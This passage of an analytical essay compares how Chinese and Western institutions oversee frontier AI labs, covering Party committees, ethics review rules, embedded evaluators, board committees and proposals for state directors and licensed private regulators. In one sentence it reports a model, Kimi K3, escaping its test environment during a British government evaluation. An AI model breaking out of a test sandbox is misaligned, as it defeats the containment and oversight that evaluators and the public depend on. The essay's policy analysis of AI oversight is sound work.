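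A more basic problem is that information travels only upwards. A Party committee can inform its superiors of a danger, but they owe no explanation to users or the company's staff if they decide to do nothing. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a comparison of four jurisdictions, credits centralised oversight with rapid enforcement but finds that it restricts outside scrutiny. The quality of the system therefore depends on whether a few officials are competent and care about the harm in question. That may be enough when a danger frightens the leadership, but it is a bad arrangement when the danger would embarrass them.

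### Consent and replacement in the West

Western labs are more open, but their oversight is partly voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He compared the plan to banking, where government examiners sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

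Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that comparing AI evaluators to bank examiners leaves out the examiners' power. Examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or force out managers, and in extreme cases can close it, while the evaluators can investigate and report. Hill said that if an AI company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and is free to ignore them, they look much like an internal compliance department, which a company can already set up without outside help.

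凤凰网 also reports her doubts about the banking model itself. Examiners have not prevented large bank failures, and critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, which may help big companies and shut out smaller ones.

Board committees have more power, but companies can change the people on them. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 left the board within days, and the nonprofit's board still chooses the members of the current safety committee.

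The Western channels still have an advantage over the Chinese ones because their failures become public and people can act on them. The account of the 2023 dismissal, Kolter's testimony and METR's complaints about its access all became public, and some of them helped lawyers and campaigners demand stronger rules. Nobody outside the Party has been able to do the same for a weak Party committee. This advantage counts for less in an emergency, because a court case about the biological model would begin after people had downloaded it.

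When a danger unfolds in a week, the most important questions are who knows about it and who can order a halt. OpenAI's committee does better on paper than any other channel here, provided that managers tell it the truth. Over several years, publication and courts matter more, because they let outsiders discover that a committee is weak and press for a better one.

### Fairer counterparts for Western committees

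Nobody designed Party committees for AI safety, so a fair comparison would set OpenAI's committee against a Chinese body with a similar job, such as the ethics committees that AI companies must now have.

An ethics committee would handle the hypothetical case better. Under the April 2026 measures, as translated by Geopolitechs, the head of a project must promptly report any change in its ethical risks. The committee can then suspend or end the project, and it can use an emergency procedure instead of the usual 30-day review. The AI measures adopt the 2023 rules in ETO's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, which require the committee to have at least seven members, some from other organisations.

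On paper, a Chinese AI company has a committee that can stop a dangerous project at the research stage, earlier than most Western arrangements would. The measures apply to every company doing sensitive work, not only to those that agreed to have a committee. But they cover research and development, so a company might argue that a finished model is outside the committee's authority. The review criteria do not mention weapons, and no public case shows a committee stopping a large model, though the system is less than a year old.

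The objection is therefore right about design. China's closest counterparts to a Western safety committee are the research ethics committee and the CAC's registration for public services. Their Western counterparts would include the European Commission, which can evaluate a model without the lab's consent. A comparison of regulators would favour China on testing before launch, because the CAC requires it, and the EU on dangers from frontier models, because its code of practice addresses them directly.

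Party committees still belong in the comparison because some people, including Hadfield and Clark, cite them as oversight. Von Carnap treats them as channels of state control that European regulators should investigate. Testing either claim requires knowing what a Party committee can see and do inside an AI company.

### What disclosure hides

The other objection is that Western failures are easier to see. Lawsuits and METR reports describe OpenAI's troubles, while a similar failure at a Chinese lab might never become public. Comparing known failures would then make the more open companies look unfairly bad.

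The difference in disclosure is large. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of them had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately. The count probably includes many minor versions, so the share of flagship models with published results could be higher. The article gives no matching count for American labs.

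Some of what is known about Chinese models comes from abroad. Kimi K3's escape from its test environment, for example, became public because a British government institute was running the test. No Chinese authority is known to have acted on a dangerous capability, but this may partly reflect missing records.

Secrecy can also hide good work. If a Party secretary had quietly persuaded a company to hold back a dangerous model, the public record would look the same as it does now. It is safest to compare powers and duties, which are mostly written down, and to give little weight to the number of scandals. The findings that a private firm's Party committee has no veto and that companies with champion platforms have no means of appeal do not depend on disclosure. The answers about what each body sees and does in practice depend on it much more.

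### A state director with published duties

Some of these elements could work together. China already places state-appointed directors on the boards of internet companies, and a director inside the company that owns a model would hear of a danger earlier than an outside regulator. To be useful for safety, the position would need several changes:

- The seat would have to be on the board of the company that owns the models, not a media subsidiary.
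- The written duties would have to name dangerous capabilities, since Weibo's golden share covers content and financing.
- The director would need test results before each release, and the power to delay one for a fixed time with written reasons.
- The director would have to publish a yearly account of these decisions, without details that could help someone to build a weapon.
- The company would need a route of appeal, so that the power did not become a way to extract favours.

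The publishing duty would be the hardest to get in China, where the terms of golden shares are seldom public. Foreign governments could force some disclosure. Von Carnap wants Germany to require suppliers of its telecoms networks to disclose their Party links and any golden shares. He also wants Germany to check for both when it reviews foreign investment.

The United States could also take government stakes in AI labs. According to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?*, the Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other labs in June 2026. The government's golden share in US Steel shows that such a stake can come with a veto. But a government that owns part of a lab also profits from its growth, as Ant's state investors would have done. It could also use a board seat to influence what a chatbot says about politicians. A narrow list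 of published duties would provide some protection against this.

### Auditors with a regulator's powers

Evaluators already inside a lab could have some of a bank examiner's authority, but they would need a law that defines when they can halt a release, a court that can hear an urgent appeal and a source of pay that the lab does not control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and asks whether developers will be willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Embedded evaluators currently have no power to require this.

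An evaluator with a veto would also need better tests. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. With a poor test, the evaluator could block a safe model or pass a dangerous one, and both mistakes would have more serious consequences than they do now.

Hadfield and Clark propose using private companies as regulators. The government would decide what outcome it wants, such as high confidence that a model does not make it much easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon. It would then license private regulators that can show they achieve this, and AI developers would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. Developers could no longer refuse oversight, but they could choose who provides it.

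The proposal's main weakness is that developers choose their own regulator. A regulator that wants customers has a reason to be lenient, and audits of the factories in Gujarat became much more honest once the factories stopped choosing and paying their auditors. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and want governments to check private regulators' results and withdraw licences from those that cut corners. They cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and Boeing's 737 MAX as cases where governments failed to do this. Assigning regulators to developers by lottery would further reduce the temptation to be lenient, but would also remove some of the competition the proposal relies on.

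They believe the same system could work in China, because each government would set its own outcomes and license the regulators it trusts. A Chinese licence could require political censorship, which an American one would not, as well as tests for weapons risks. Chinese standards already let developers hire outside assessors. The standards also provide for outsiders to test and audit models with published weights, according to The Straits Times, so the first step would be to make such tests compulsory for the most capable models.

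### Party secretaries as a reporting line

The Party could also instruct its secretaries in AI companies to report dangerous test results immediately, as they already pass on other matters. This would need an agreed definition of a dangerous result, since secretaries from human resources could not judge one themselves. It would also need a technical agency to receive the reports, and protection for secretaries who report results the chief executive wants to hide.

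The report would still go only upwards. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that truly independent regulators are unrealistic in China but that competent and fairly transparent ones are possible, and cites the country's civil nuclear industry as a success. For AI, a similar approach might mean publishing how many dangerous results secretaries reported, how quickly the agency responded and how many releases it delayed. Outsiders could then begin to judge whether the Party's presence inside these companies makes their models safer.
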